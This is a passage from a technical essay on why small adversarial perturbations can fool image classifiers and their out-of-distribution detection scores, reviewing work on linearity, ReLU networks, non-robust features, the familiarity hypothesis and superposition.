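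For the MSP, the usual remedy is to attack the logits. An attacker can raise zⱼ − zₖ, the difference between a rival's logit and the top one. Its short vector, eⱼ − eₖ, has the same length however confident the classifier is. Attacking the quantity that Lyons Keenan and colleagues use also works. At (20, 1, 0) its short vector is (0.667, −0.333, −0.333), while the one for log MSP is practically zero. Their quantity is flat where all the probabilities are equal, but PGD's random start will normally move the image off that spot. Raising the temperature during the attack also helps, since at T = 10 the MSP for these logits is only 0.778. The energy score's short vector never vanishes, because the entries of p always add up to 1.

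A score is robust at an image if no image within the budget has a very different score. A vanishing gradient doesn't establish this, because it gives only the slope at the current point, and the score may still drop steeply well within the budget. The MSP's apparent advantage over energy on attacked CIFAR-100 images is therefore suspect.

An attack that doesn't use gradients can test whether flat gradients are holding PGD back. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted Square Attack to try changes to the image and keep those that move the entropy of the probabilities in the desired direction. If flat gradients had been holding PGD back on their classifier, Square Attack should have done better than PGD, but it did worse. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, 1,000 rounds of Square Attack on the OOD images left an AUROC of 78.39%, while PGD brought it down to 67.93%. Perturbations made against another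 robust detector, ATD, left 78.34%. Neither result suggests that this network's gradients were misleading PGD, but these results don't show whether the same is true of ordinary classifiers with saturated probabilities.

### What a change costs in logits

We can compare how far the logits must move to change the label with how far they must move to change the score. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* proves that the label can change only if the logits move a Euclidean distance of at least the gap between the two largest logits divided by √2. This holds for any network. For logits of (2, 1, 0), the gap is 1, so the logits must move at least about 0.71, the distance to the tie at (1.5, 1.5, 0).

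*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for energy. Because the vector p is never longer than 1, the energy score can't change by more than the length of the change in the logits. Raising the score by 1 therefore requires a logit change of length at least 1, or about 1.28 if the attacker moves only the top logit. For an uncertain image like this one, the two lengths are similar.

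For a confident image with logits (20, 1, 0), an attacker must move the logits by at least 13.4 to change the label, but still only by about 1 to lower the energy score by 1. If the score is only slightly above the detector's threshold, the attacker can get a familiar image rejected with a far smaller change than a new label would require.

The short vectors in these formulas are never longer than √2, so when a change of 8/255 per pixel moves a score by several units, the amplification must happen between the pixels and the logits.

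## How can a change too small to see inflate a logit?

A logit depends on every colour value in the image, and an attacker can change each value slightly in whichever direction raises that logit. One such change has almost no effect, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that this linear accumulation of small effects is the main cause of adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had mostly blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

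### Many small effects in one sum

Their argument starts from a logit that is just a weighted sum of the n pixel values, z = w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes it by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to set δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), which makes every product positive. The logit then rises by

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The logit can rise by ε × m × n, where ε is the most each pixel can change, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of pixels. The budget limits the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels that can change.

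Suppose the budget is 8/255, the image has 3,072 values and the weights have an average size of 0.1. If each change matches the sign of its weight, the logit can rise by 0.0314 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. A random pattern of plus and minus 8/255 changes every value by just as much, but its products with the weights mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1, the typical shift is 0.0314 × 0.1 × √3,072, or about 0.17. Matching the signs therefore moves the logit about 55 times as far, which is why a classifier can tolerate camera noise and still be fooled by an attacker.

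The table shows what these shifts do to the scores when all ten logits start at 0 and only one of them moves.

| Change to one logit | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 2.30 |
| +0.17 (random signs) | 0.117 | 2.32 |
| +9.6 (signs matched to the weights) | 0.999 | 9.64 |

In practice the other nine logits would move too. If their weights are unrelated to those of the chosen class, the matched pattern moves each by about 0.17, as a random pattern would, which hardly changes the result.

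An attacker who only wants a high energy score should still favour one class. When all ten probabilities are 0.1, the energy gradient is the average of the ten rows of the logit Jacobian, which largely cancel if they are unrelated. With weights of plus or minus 0.1 whose signs are independent from class to class, a single signed step along this average would raise every logit by about 2.4 and bring the energy score to about 4.7. PGD can do better, because once one class's probability rises above the others, its row makes up a larger share of the next gradient.

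The weight of 0.1 is only an illustration. With an average weight of 0.01, the logit would rise by less than 1 and the MSP would reach only about 0.23, so the size of the weights matters as much as their number. The pixel range also limits the attacker, since a value already at 1 can't go up. In an image of only zeros and ones, about half of the desired changes would be impossible, but the logit would still rise by about 4.8, taking the MSP to 0.93.

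Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method to test this idea. On handwritten digits attacked with a budget of 0.25, a purely linear softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9% and an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size, about 64/255, is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. The paper's well-known example on a large photograph used a change of only 0.007, close to one step in an 8-bit image file.

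Training with random noise of the same size barely helped. A maxout network trained with random changes of plus or minus ε still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, as expected if the harm comes from matching signs.

### Straight pieces and curved wholes

Most deep image classifiers come close to being many weighted sums rather than one, because they use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For any given image, each ReLU is therefore either on or off. As long as a perturbation switches none of them, the network only takes weighted sums of weighted sums, so each logit is still a weighted sum of the pixels.

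Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write this out. Around an image x the logits are exactly

z = Vx + a

V is the product of all the layers' weight matrices, with the units that are off set to zero. It is therefore the logit Jacobian J, and Jδ is the exact change in the logits as long as no unit switches on or off. Each hidden unit contributes one flat boundary to the region where this formula holds. Convolutions, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling all preserve this form.

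We can learn little about an attack from that alone, because the regions may be far smaller than the budget. For example, a logit could depend on one pixel and zigzag, rising with a slope of 100 for 0.001, then falling with a slope of −100 for 0.001, and so on. A ReLU network can compute this function, which is exactly affine on every piece. Extrapolating the starting slope over a budget of 8/255 gives a rise of about 3.1, but the logit never rises by more than 0.1.

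What an attacker actually gains is the average slope along the way:

z(x + δ) − z(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇z(x + tδ) · δ dt

The shift is large if the slope along δ stays mostly positive from t = 0 to t = 1. A constant gradient would guarantee this, but the gradient can also change a good deal and still point in roughly the same direction.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the stricter idea. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line through pixel space enters a new linear region. They followed the line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart, which the network labelled differently. The line crossed many regions, and in one set of normally trained networks the median line crossed 1.36 times as many as a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradients along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than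 250% on average. They conclude that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

They have refuted the claim that an image and its adversarial counterpart share one linear region, or even nearly the same gradient, but I don't think they have refuted the weaker claim that many small effects add up. A gradient in thousands of dimensions can change greatly in directions the attacker isn't using, and those changes don't contribute to the integral above. It also matters which gradient they measured. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss, Jᵀ(p − e_y). For a confidently labelled image, p − e_y starts close to zero and grows as the label's probability falls. If the 250% refers to this gradient, part of it could arise even if J were constant.

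Goodfellow and colleagues plotted all ten logits for one digit as they moved the image along the gradient-sign direction. The curves consist of long, nearly straight stretches. One digit is little evidence, and a digit classifier is an easy case, but logits along the line of attack are the right thing to measure.

### What mathematicians have proved about random networks

Some networks are nearly linear across far more than one region. This has been proved for fully connected networks with random weights and a single output f, whose sign is the label. If we read f as the difference between the logits of two classes, the MSP is 1 / (1 + exp(−|f|)).

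A linear function w·x shows why high dimension matters. If w points in a random direction in n dimensions, |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n, where the double bars denote Euclidean length. The nearest point where the sign changes is |w·x|/‖w‖ away, or about ‖x‖/√n. For an image with 3,072 values, that is about 1/55 of the length of x. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the distance is about 0.5, while a budget of 8/255 per value allows a perturbation of length up to 1.74.

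Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that random ReLU networks behave similarly if each layer is far narrower than the one before. For most choices of the weights, following the gradient for a distance of ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. The gradient may change along the way, but too few units switch off within this distance to shrink it towards zero, so an attacker who keeps following it keeps making progress.

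Real networks often widen from one layer to the next. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removes the narrowing condition for networks with one hidden layer and needs only one step along the gradient. With ReLU, the hidden layer must be wider than the input by a factor of about log² n, and may have nearly exp(n^0.24) units. A separate theorem covers smooth activation functions. In both cases the step length is a constant times ‖x‖/√n, and the constant grows slowly with the required probability of success.

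For a network with smooth activations and an input scaled so that ‖x‖ = √n, the output and its gradient both have size about 1, so a step of length about 1 should be enough to change the output's sign. Moving a distance R changes the gradient by only about R/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so curvature becomes important only when R approaches √n, the length of the input itself. ReLU networks have kinks instead of smooth curvature, and their gradient jumps over very short distances, but each of the many hidden units contributes so little that the jumps average out over longer steps.

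Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, without requiring the layers to narrow. The perturbation's length is again a constant times ‖x‖/√n. They also proved that the step flips the output's sign and leaves it at least as far from zero as before. In the two-class reading, the attacked input gets the wrong label with an MSP at least as high as the original's. The theorem implies nothing comparable for the energy score, because f gives only the difference between the two logits.

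However, the theorem requires every layer, including the input, to be wider than a large power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. In the proof, the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer, 3,072 inputs and the unspecified constant set to 1, the minimum width would exceed 10²⁰⁰. The constant in the perturbation's length also grows exponentially with depth. The theorem therefore describes a trend at enormous sizes and gives no usable number for a ResNet-18.

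Bartlett and colleagues also show that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of the input dimension can compute an almost constant function, so no small perturbation changes its sign. Such a network would be useless as a classifier, but the result shows that high input dimension and many ReLUs don't make adversarial examples inevitable.

### What training changes

Training moves the weights away from their random starting values, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, as random ones are. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, scaled the images to a length of 28, and looked for adversarial examples for 1,000 of them. For most images, they found one a few units away. Here ‖x‖/√n is 1, so the prediction has the right order of magnitude, at least for small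 networks on simple images.

Proofs about trained networks have so far dealt with simplified settings. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites results both for and against robustness. A 2023 paper proves that adversarial examples exist in two-layer ReLU networks when the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Another 2023 paper describes the built-in bias of gradient training as a "double-edged sword" that sets generalization against robustness. A third proves that gradient training learns robust classifiers for a certain mixture of Gaussian clusters. The results evidently depend on the structure of the data, and photographs don't exactly fit any of these descriptions.

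Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines than ordinary networks, so the robust networks were closer to linear. This seems to conflict with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear", but it fits the formula ε Σ|wᵢ| well. A perfectly linear logit resists small perturbations if its weights are small enough relative to the gaps between logits. A logit is vulnerable when its slope is steep in thousands of pixels at once and stays steep across the perturbation budget.

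### Scaling an image without limit

Hein and colleagues used the piecewise affine form to prove something stronger about confidence, but for inputs far away from any real image. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The ray αx crosses regions of the network one after another. There are only finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. Beyond some α the ray must therefore stay in a single region for good, and each logit becomes a straight line in α:

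z_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k

Here s_k is the dot product of x with row k of that region's matrix V. If no two rows are identical, one slope is larger than all the others for almost every x. The gap between that logit and each of its rivals grows in proportion to α, so the MSP tends to 1. Temperature scaling divides the gaps by a constant and can only delay this.

The energy score behaves differently. In the last region it equals log Σ exp(α s_k + a_k), and for large α the term with the largest slope outweighs all the rest. If k is the class with that slope, then

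energy score(αx) ≈ α s_k + a_k

The error in this approximation tends to 0, so the energy score grows without limit if the largest slope is positive, levels off if it is zero, and falls without limit if it is negative. Suppose the three logits along a ray are −α, −2α and −3α. At α = 10 the MSP is 0.99995, but the energy score is −10. An MSP detector would almost certainly accept this input, while an energy detector would very probably reject it.

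Training on labels doesn't determine which of these cases occurs, because shifting all the logits by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. For example, subtracting a large enough multiple of the image's total brightness from every logit would make all the slopes along any non-black image negative. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the image by α multiplies the logits by α. The slopes are therefore the original image's logits, and the energy score grows along the ray whenever at least one of them is positive.

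Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because it lets the scaling factor α go to infinity and pixel values can't go above 1. To find out how much scaling is needed in practice, they scaled random noise until the classifier's top probability reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they clipped the scaled noise back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images on each dataset still had a top probability above 95%.

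These clipped images are valid inputs, but they are far from the original noise. With a factor of 8.1, clipping sets nearly nine in ten colour values to 1. The experiment shows that classifiers can be very confident about meaningless images, and the theorem explains why this confidence has no natural limit. We can't infer from either how much the score changes within 8/255 of a given photograph. For that we still need the slopes near the photograph and some reason to expect them to persist.

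### Networks that lose confidence with distance

A radial-basis-function (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way far from its data. Its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points:

z_k(x) = Σₗ c_kl exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from every training point, all the bumps vanish, so the logits tend to 0 and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate the distance required, which depends on the width of the bumps, the coefficients and the number of classes. The energy score tends to log K (2.30 for ten classes) instead of growing or falling without limit.

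Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a shallow RBF network on digits. Under the same attack with a budget of 0.25, it mislabeled 55.4% of them, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A detector using that confidence could have flagged most of the mistakes. They also fed 10,000 random noise images to several digit classifiers. The maxout network gave some class a probability above 0.5 on 98.35% of the images, while the RBF network did so on none.

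RBF networks generalize poorly, which is why they haven't replaced ReLU networks. A unit that is active only near particular points responds weakly to a digit that has been shifted or redrawn. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions and other designs with quadratic units, but every model that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data. They suggest that the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to attack.

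### Attacked noise

In their experiments closest to a score attack, Hein and colleagues started from blurred noise and ran 200 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.3, to raise the largest softmax probability (MSP). The table gives the AUROC of the MSP, in percent, for separating real test images from the noise.

| Trained on | Clean noise | Attacked noise | Attacked, after training on noise | Attacked, after training on attacked noise |
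|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.8 | 3.1 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| House numbers | 94.3 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 99.8 |

On ordinary classifiers, the attack reversed the ranking almost completely. Its budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the results at 8/255. But the attacked noise still contained nothing that looked like a digit or an animal, so the high confidence was a real detection error.

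The last two columns come from retrained classifiers. Outlier exposure trained on plain noise worked for digits, but it failed on the other three datasets when PGD altered the test noise. Training on PGD-altered noise worked on all four, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 8.87% to 8.44%. These classifiers were still ReLU networks, so a piecewise affine classifier can avoid high confidence near a noise image.

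The scaling theorem still holds after the same training. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. When the scaled images were clipped to valid pixel values, training reduced the share of overconfident predictions from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to zero on CIFAR-100. The theorem doesn't rule out this improvement within the valid pixel range.

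### Does dimension really explain it?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the dimension argument leaves out the original activation w·x, which grows with the number of pixels just as the attacker's contribution w·δ does, so their ratio stays the same. To test this, they enlarged images of threes and sevens from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions gave the attacker no advantage.

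They are right about enlarged images. The theorems differ in how well the weights match the image. The weights of their classifier look roughly like the average three minus the average seven, so a real three matches them across the whole image, and w·x grows in proportion to n. Random weights have no such relation to the image, so w·x grows only in proportion to √n, while the attacker's shift grows in proportion to n. High dimension helps the attacker to the extent that natural images match the weights poorly, because the attacker's change can match the weights perfectly.

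Their second example is a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained weights are close to 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can shift the weighted sum by about 157, but a black image's sum is about 2,500 from the boundary. An attacker would have to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then hesitate too. The shift therefore has to be judged against the gap between the classes.

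Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is boundary tilting. Suppose every training image has the value 0.5 at a certain pixel x₂, and another pixel x₁ determines the class. The classifier

z = (x₁ − 0.5) + 100 (x₂ − 0.5)

labels all the data correctly, because the second term is always zero. Yet changing x₂ by 0.01 moves z by 1, more than x₁ can move it by going from the boundary to either end of its range. Training on labels doesn't penalize the weight of 100 unless some regularization does. Tanay and Griffin found such tilting in their digit classifiers. With strong regularization the weights lay about 4 degrees from the line joining the two class averages, and with weak regularization about 83 degrees. The tilted classifiers gave way to much smaller perturbations, which looked like noise.

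I read tilting as an explanation of where the steep slopes come from. The shift is still ε Σ|wᵢ|, but the training data did not keep some of the weights small. Tilting also matters for OOD detection even without an attacker, because an unfamiliar image may have quite different values at x₂ and so produce a very large logit by accident.

Tanay and Griffin go further and hypothesize that adversarial examples in deep networks are a kind of overfitting. But Goodfellow and colleagues stress that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different images, and that the two networks often agree on the wrong class. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both mislabelled an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Such agreement is hard to explain by overfitting to the quirks of one training set, though patterns common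 to many training sets could produce it.

### Networks without ReLU

The evidence suggests that near-linearity doesn't depend on ReLU, so replacing the activation function probably wouldn't be a cure. The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues for smooth activations has the same perturbation size as their ReLU theorem. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a related result for random two-layer networks with a broader class of activation functions. As the input dimension and the width of the hidden layer grow, one gradient step flips the output's sign with a probability tending to 1, and the step becomes negligible compared with the input. The theorem gives no rate for the general case, and its result depends on the scale of the input, which cancels out for a ReLU network without biases. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that although sigmoid units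 flatten out for large inputs, engineers tune such networks to stay mostly in the steep, nearly linear middle, because otherwise they train badly.

Vision transformers are even further from being piecewise affine. They cut the image into patches and mix information between patches by attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Their logits are therefore curved even where no unit switches, and none of the theorems above covers them. They still have a Jacobian at every image, and the integral for the change in a logit holds for them as it does for any differentiable network. Whether their slopes persist across a perturbation of 8/255 has to be measured.

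The result about scaling can fail for networks that normalize their features to a roughly fixed length before the output layer, as many vision transformers do. Each logit is then a dot product between a row of weights and a vector of limited length, so it can't exceed a fixed bound however large the input becomes, and the MSP may not approach 1. This bound also limits how high an attacker can push the energy score, but it gives little protection because the detector's threshold lies below the scores of most familiar images. An unfamiliar image can therefore pass with logits in the normal range.

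## Do the scores rely on the same fragile features as the label?

The scores probably rely largely on the same fragile features as the label, although the evidence is much stronger for the label. An attacker can inflate a logit because it is sensitive to small changes in thousands of pixels, and training must have produced that sensitivity. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that much of it exists because it improves accuracy. Photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label, and a classifier trained only for accuracy uses them alongside features people recognize, such as ears and tails.

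### Useful, robust and fragile

Ilyas and colleagues call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, so the activations h(x) are only one example. They rescale each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

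E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its agreement with the label turns negative under attack.

Suppose two pixel values, A and B, both measured from mid-grey, vary independently around averages that depend on the class. The table gives their averages for class +1, and class −1 has the same averages with opposite signs. The budget is 8/255.

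| Pixel value | Average | Standard deviation within the class | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.89 | −0.51 |

B predicts the class better than A on ordinary images, although no person would see it. If the values follow normal distributions, the most accurate classifier computes the difference between the two logits as 8A + 400B and labels 98.7% of images correctly. With A alone, it would label 84% correctly. For a typical image of class +1, A contributes 2 to the difference and B contributes 8. An attacker who lowers B by 8/255 reduces the difference by 12.5 and changes the label, while the same change to A reduces it by only 0.25.

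### Training on wrong labels

To show that real photographs contain features like B, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and picked a target class for each training image. They perturbed each image slightly until the classifier assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

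They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible content has no relation to the new labels. With fixed targets, each class is always given the same new label. For example, every dog becomes a cat, so the visible content consistently points to a wrong answer. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

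| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is more convincing because a classifier that had learned from the dogs visible in the training images would label clean dogs as cats. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a little visible information can leak into the random version, but in the fixed version such a leak would lower the accuracy. The new classifier must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also hold in ordinary photographs.

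They also ran roughly the reverse experiment. Starting from unrelated images, they adjusted the pixels until the activations in an adversarially trained network matched those of a training image. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images had good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the classifier still had good accuracy but almost no resistance.

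### From the label to the score

The definitions apply to detection if we replace the class label y with s, where s = +1 for an ID image and s = −1 for an OOD image. Ilyas and colleagues don't make this extension. It is complicated by the fact that a feature's usefulness for detection depends on which OOD images we consider, whereas the classifier learned its features without seeing any of them.

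The two-pixel classifier shows how one fragile feature could determine both the label and the confidence score. A blank grey image has A = B = 0, so the logits are equal and the MSP is 0.5. If an attacker raises B by 8/255, the MSP rises to 0.999996, above the 0.99995 of a typical real image. A classifier that used only A would give the attacked grey image an MSP of 0.56 and a typical real image 0.88.

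A post-hoc score is a feature in this broad sense. It is useful on ordinary images but non-robust, because PGD can reverse its ranking. The useful information in the score may still be robust. For example, the score could be the sum of a robust, informative part and a fragile part that is always near zero on ordinary images. An attacker would then reverse the ranking by changing the fragile part, which carries no information.

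Ilyas and colleagues credit this kind of construction to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) and concede that their definitions allow it. They reply that their experiment rules it out for labels, because no model could learn to classify clean images from a pattern that carries no information. The same argument can't be made for the scores until someone runs a similar experiment on them.

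### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose an explanation for how such scores behave on ordinary images. Many of the activations h(x) respond to patterns from the training classes. An image of an unknown class contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer features and its logits are lower. On this explanation, the score is low because familiar features are missing, not necessarily because the network detected something new. They state the hypothesis for the maximum logit. It extends easily to the energy score, but less directly to the MSP, which depends only on the differences between logits.

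If the hypothesis is right, an attacker can get the detector to accept a mailbox by adding faint traces of one familiar class that the network responds to, without hiding anything about the mailbox.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other four as unknown. Images from the known classes averaged about 10 activations above 1, and images from the unknown classes about 6. In another experiment, with eight known and seven unknown kinds of object, they blurred the object in each known image but left the background sharp. If an activation fell, it had been responding to something on the object. They then worked out which activations were responsible for the low logits of unknown images.

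For the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, object-sensitive activations lowered the logit by 7.53. Activations that respond to parts of an object and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.23 of that drop. Across all 857 unknown images, these activations explained virtually all the variation in the score.

Two other tests could have contradicted the hypothesis. If it is right, blurring the objects in known images should make them look unfamiliar, and blurring lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. Training on more classes should also supply more features, and adding 80 CIFAR-100 classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the ten original logits.

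These results are good evidence that the maximum logit falls when familiar features are missing, but they provide little evidence about which pixel patterns activate those features. Strong blurring removes both a bird's wing and any faint texture on it, so an activation that falls may have been responding to the wing, the texture, or both.

### The length of the feature vector

Work on feature norms describes much the same effect. The norm ‖h(x)‖ is the length of the vector of activations, and each logit is

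zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h(x)‖ cos θₖ + bₖ

where wₖ is the class's row of weights, bₖ its bias and θₖ the angle between wₖ and h(x). Without biases, doubling h(x) turns logits of (2, 1, 0) into (4, 2, 0). The MSP rises from 0.665 to 0.867 and the energy score from 2.41 to 4.14. Halving h(x) lowers them to 0.506 and 1.68.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes the longer feature vectors of familiar images to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards large activations. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) found that OOD images cluster around one centre in feature space, and used distance from it as a score. Dietterich and Guyer likewise found that their unknown images lay mostly in the middle of the feature space, with the known classes further out.

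The pattern isn't universal. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that some models violate the basic assumptions of norm-based detectors. It also shows that a short vector can have the opposite effect on another kind of score. A Mahalanobis detector accepted all of the OOD images when their activations shrank to about half their length.

If an attacker increases the norm of h(x) without changing its direction, both scores rise and the predicted class stays the same (again ignoring biases). A fragile pattern that mainly changes the norm would therefore affect detection but hardly affect the label. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* notes that attacks and unrecognizable images can activate a network's filters, but it doesn't identify which patterns do so.

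### Adding familiar features and hiding them

Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could very easily raise at least one logit and so hide an unknown object. They were less sure that an attacker could lower enough logits to make a known object look new. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the maximum logit of a small network trained on 20 classes of TinyImageNet, with 180 other classes as the unknowns. Without an attack, the AUROC was 83%.

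| Attack | Budget | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown images pushed up, one step | 0.07 | 12% |
| Unknown images pushed up, many steps | 0.07 | 1% |
| Known images pushed down, one step | 0.04 | 34% |
| Known images pushed down, many steps | 0.07 | 6% |

A budget of 0.07 is about 18/255, more than twice the usual 8/255. One-step attacks could raise the median score of unknown images above the 99th percentile of ordinary test scores, but they couldn't lower the median for known images below the 1st percentile. We would expect this under the hypothesis, because raising the score requires the features of only one class, whereas lowering it requires suppressing the features of all classes.

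However, the asymmetry doesn't hold everywhere. Stoica and colleagues tested the energy score with perturbations of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, raising the scores of OOD images did more damage than lowering the scores of ID images. The reverse was true on CIFAR-100, even though familiar features should be harder to hide when there are a hundred classes.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried attacks that push every image's score in the same direction. Raising the scores largely preserved the ranking, because the known images' scores rose too, but lowering them destroyed it, because the known images' scores tended to fall further. One explanation is that known images had more familiar features to lose. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by contrast, reports that softmax scores fall less for known images. Both findings can be true, because the MSP of a familiar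 image is often saturated.

These experiments confirm that the score is easy to raise, but they don't show whether the perturbation adds faint versions of real class patterns or something else that happens to activate the same features.

### What else a perturbation might contain

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples come from aberrations of one classifier rather than from any property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues summarize his result as showing that these perturbations don't transfer to other networks and that training on them doesn't produce a good classifier. They reply that they never claimed useful features were the only cause of adversarial examples, and that a network that uses fragile features is vulnerable whatever other weaknesses it has.

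Both sides can be right, because Nakkiran proved that such examples exist, but not that PGD usually finds them. His result means that removing every useful fragile feature from a classifier might not protect its scores. An attacker could still raise the energy score by exploiting oddities specific to that network.

Ilyas and colleagues have evidence that ordinary attacks are different. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled images with fixed targets. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images, as one would expect if the networks share fragile features.

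In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features should count as features. They built training sets that contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and used them for four kinds of training. One was ordinary training on labels. In the other three, the network learned without labels by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. For each kind, they measured how well a simple classifier performed using what the network had learned, as a fraction of its performance using a network trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

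Li and colleagues set a stricter standard than Ilyas and colleagues, since a pattern can predict labels without being useful for filling in patches. The MSP and the energy score come from classifiers trained on labels, so an attacker needs only a pattern that predicts labels. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one kind of learning rarely fool networks trained in another way. If that holds for scores too, a perturbation that raises a classifier's energy score may have little effect on a detector built on self-supervised features, until the attacker targets that detector.

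A newer explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few are active at a time, which is called superposition. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this overlap. If 200 unrelated features each have an activation of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.1 with a "dog ear" feature, that feature's apparent activation rises by 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2, even though the image contains no trace of a dog's ear. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links overlapping features to adversarial vulnerability.

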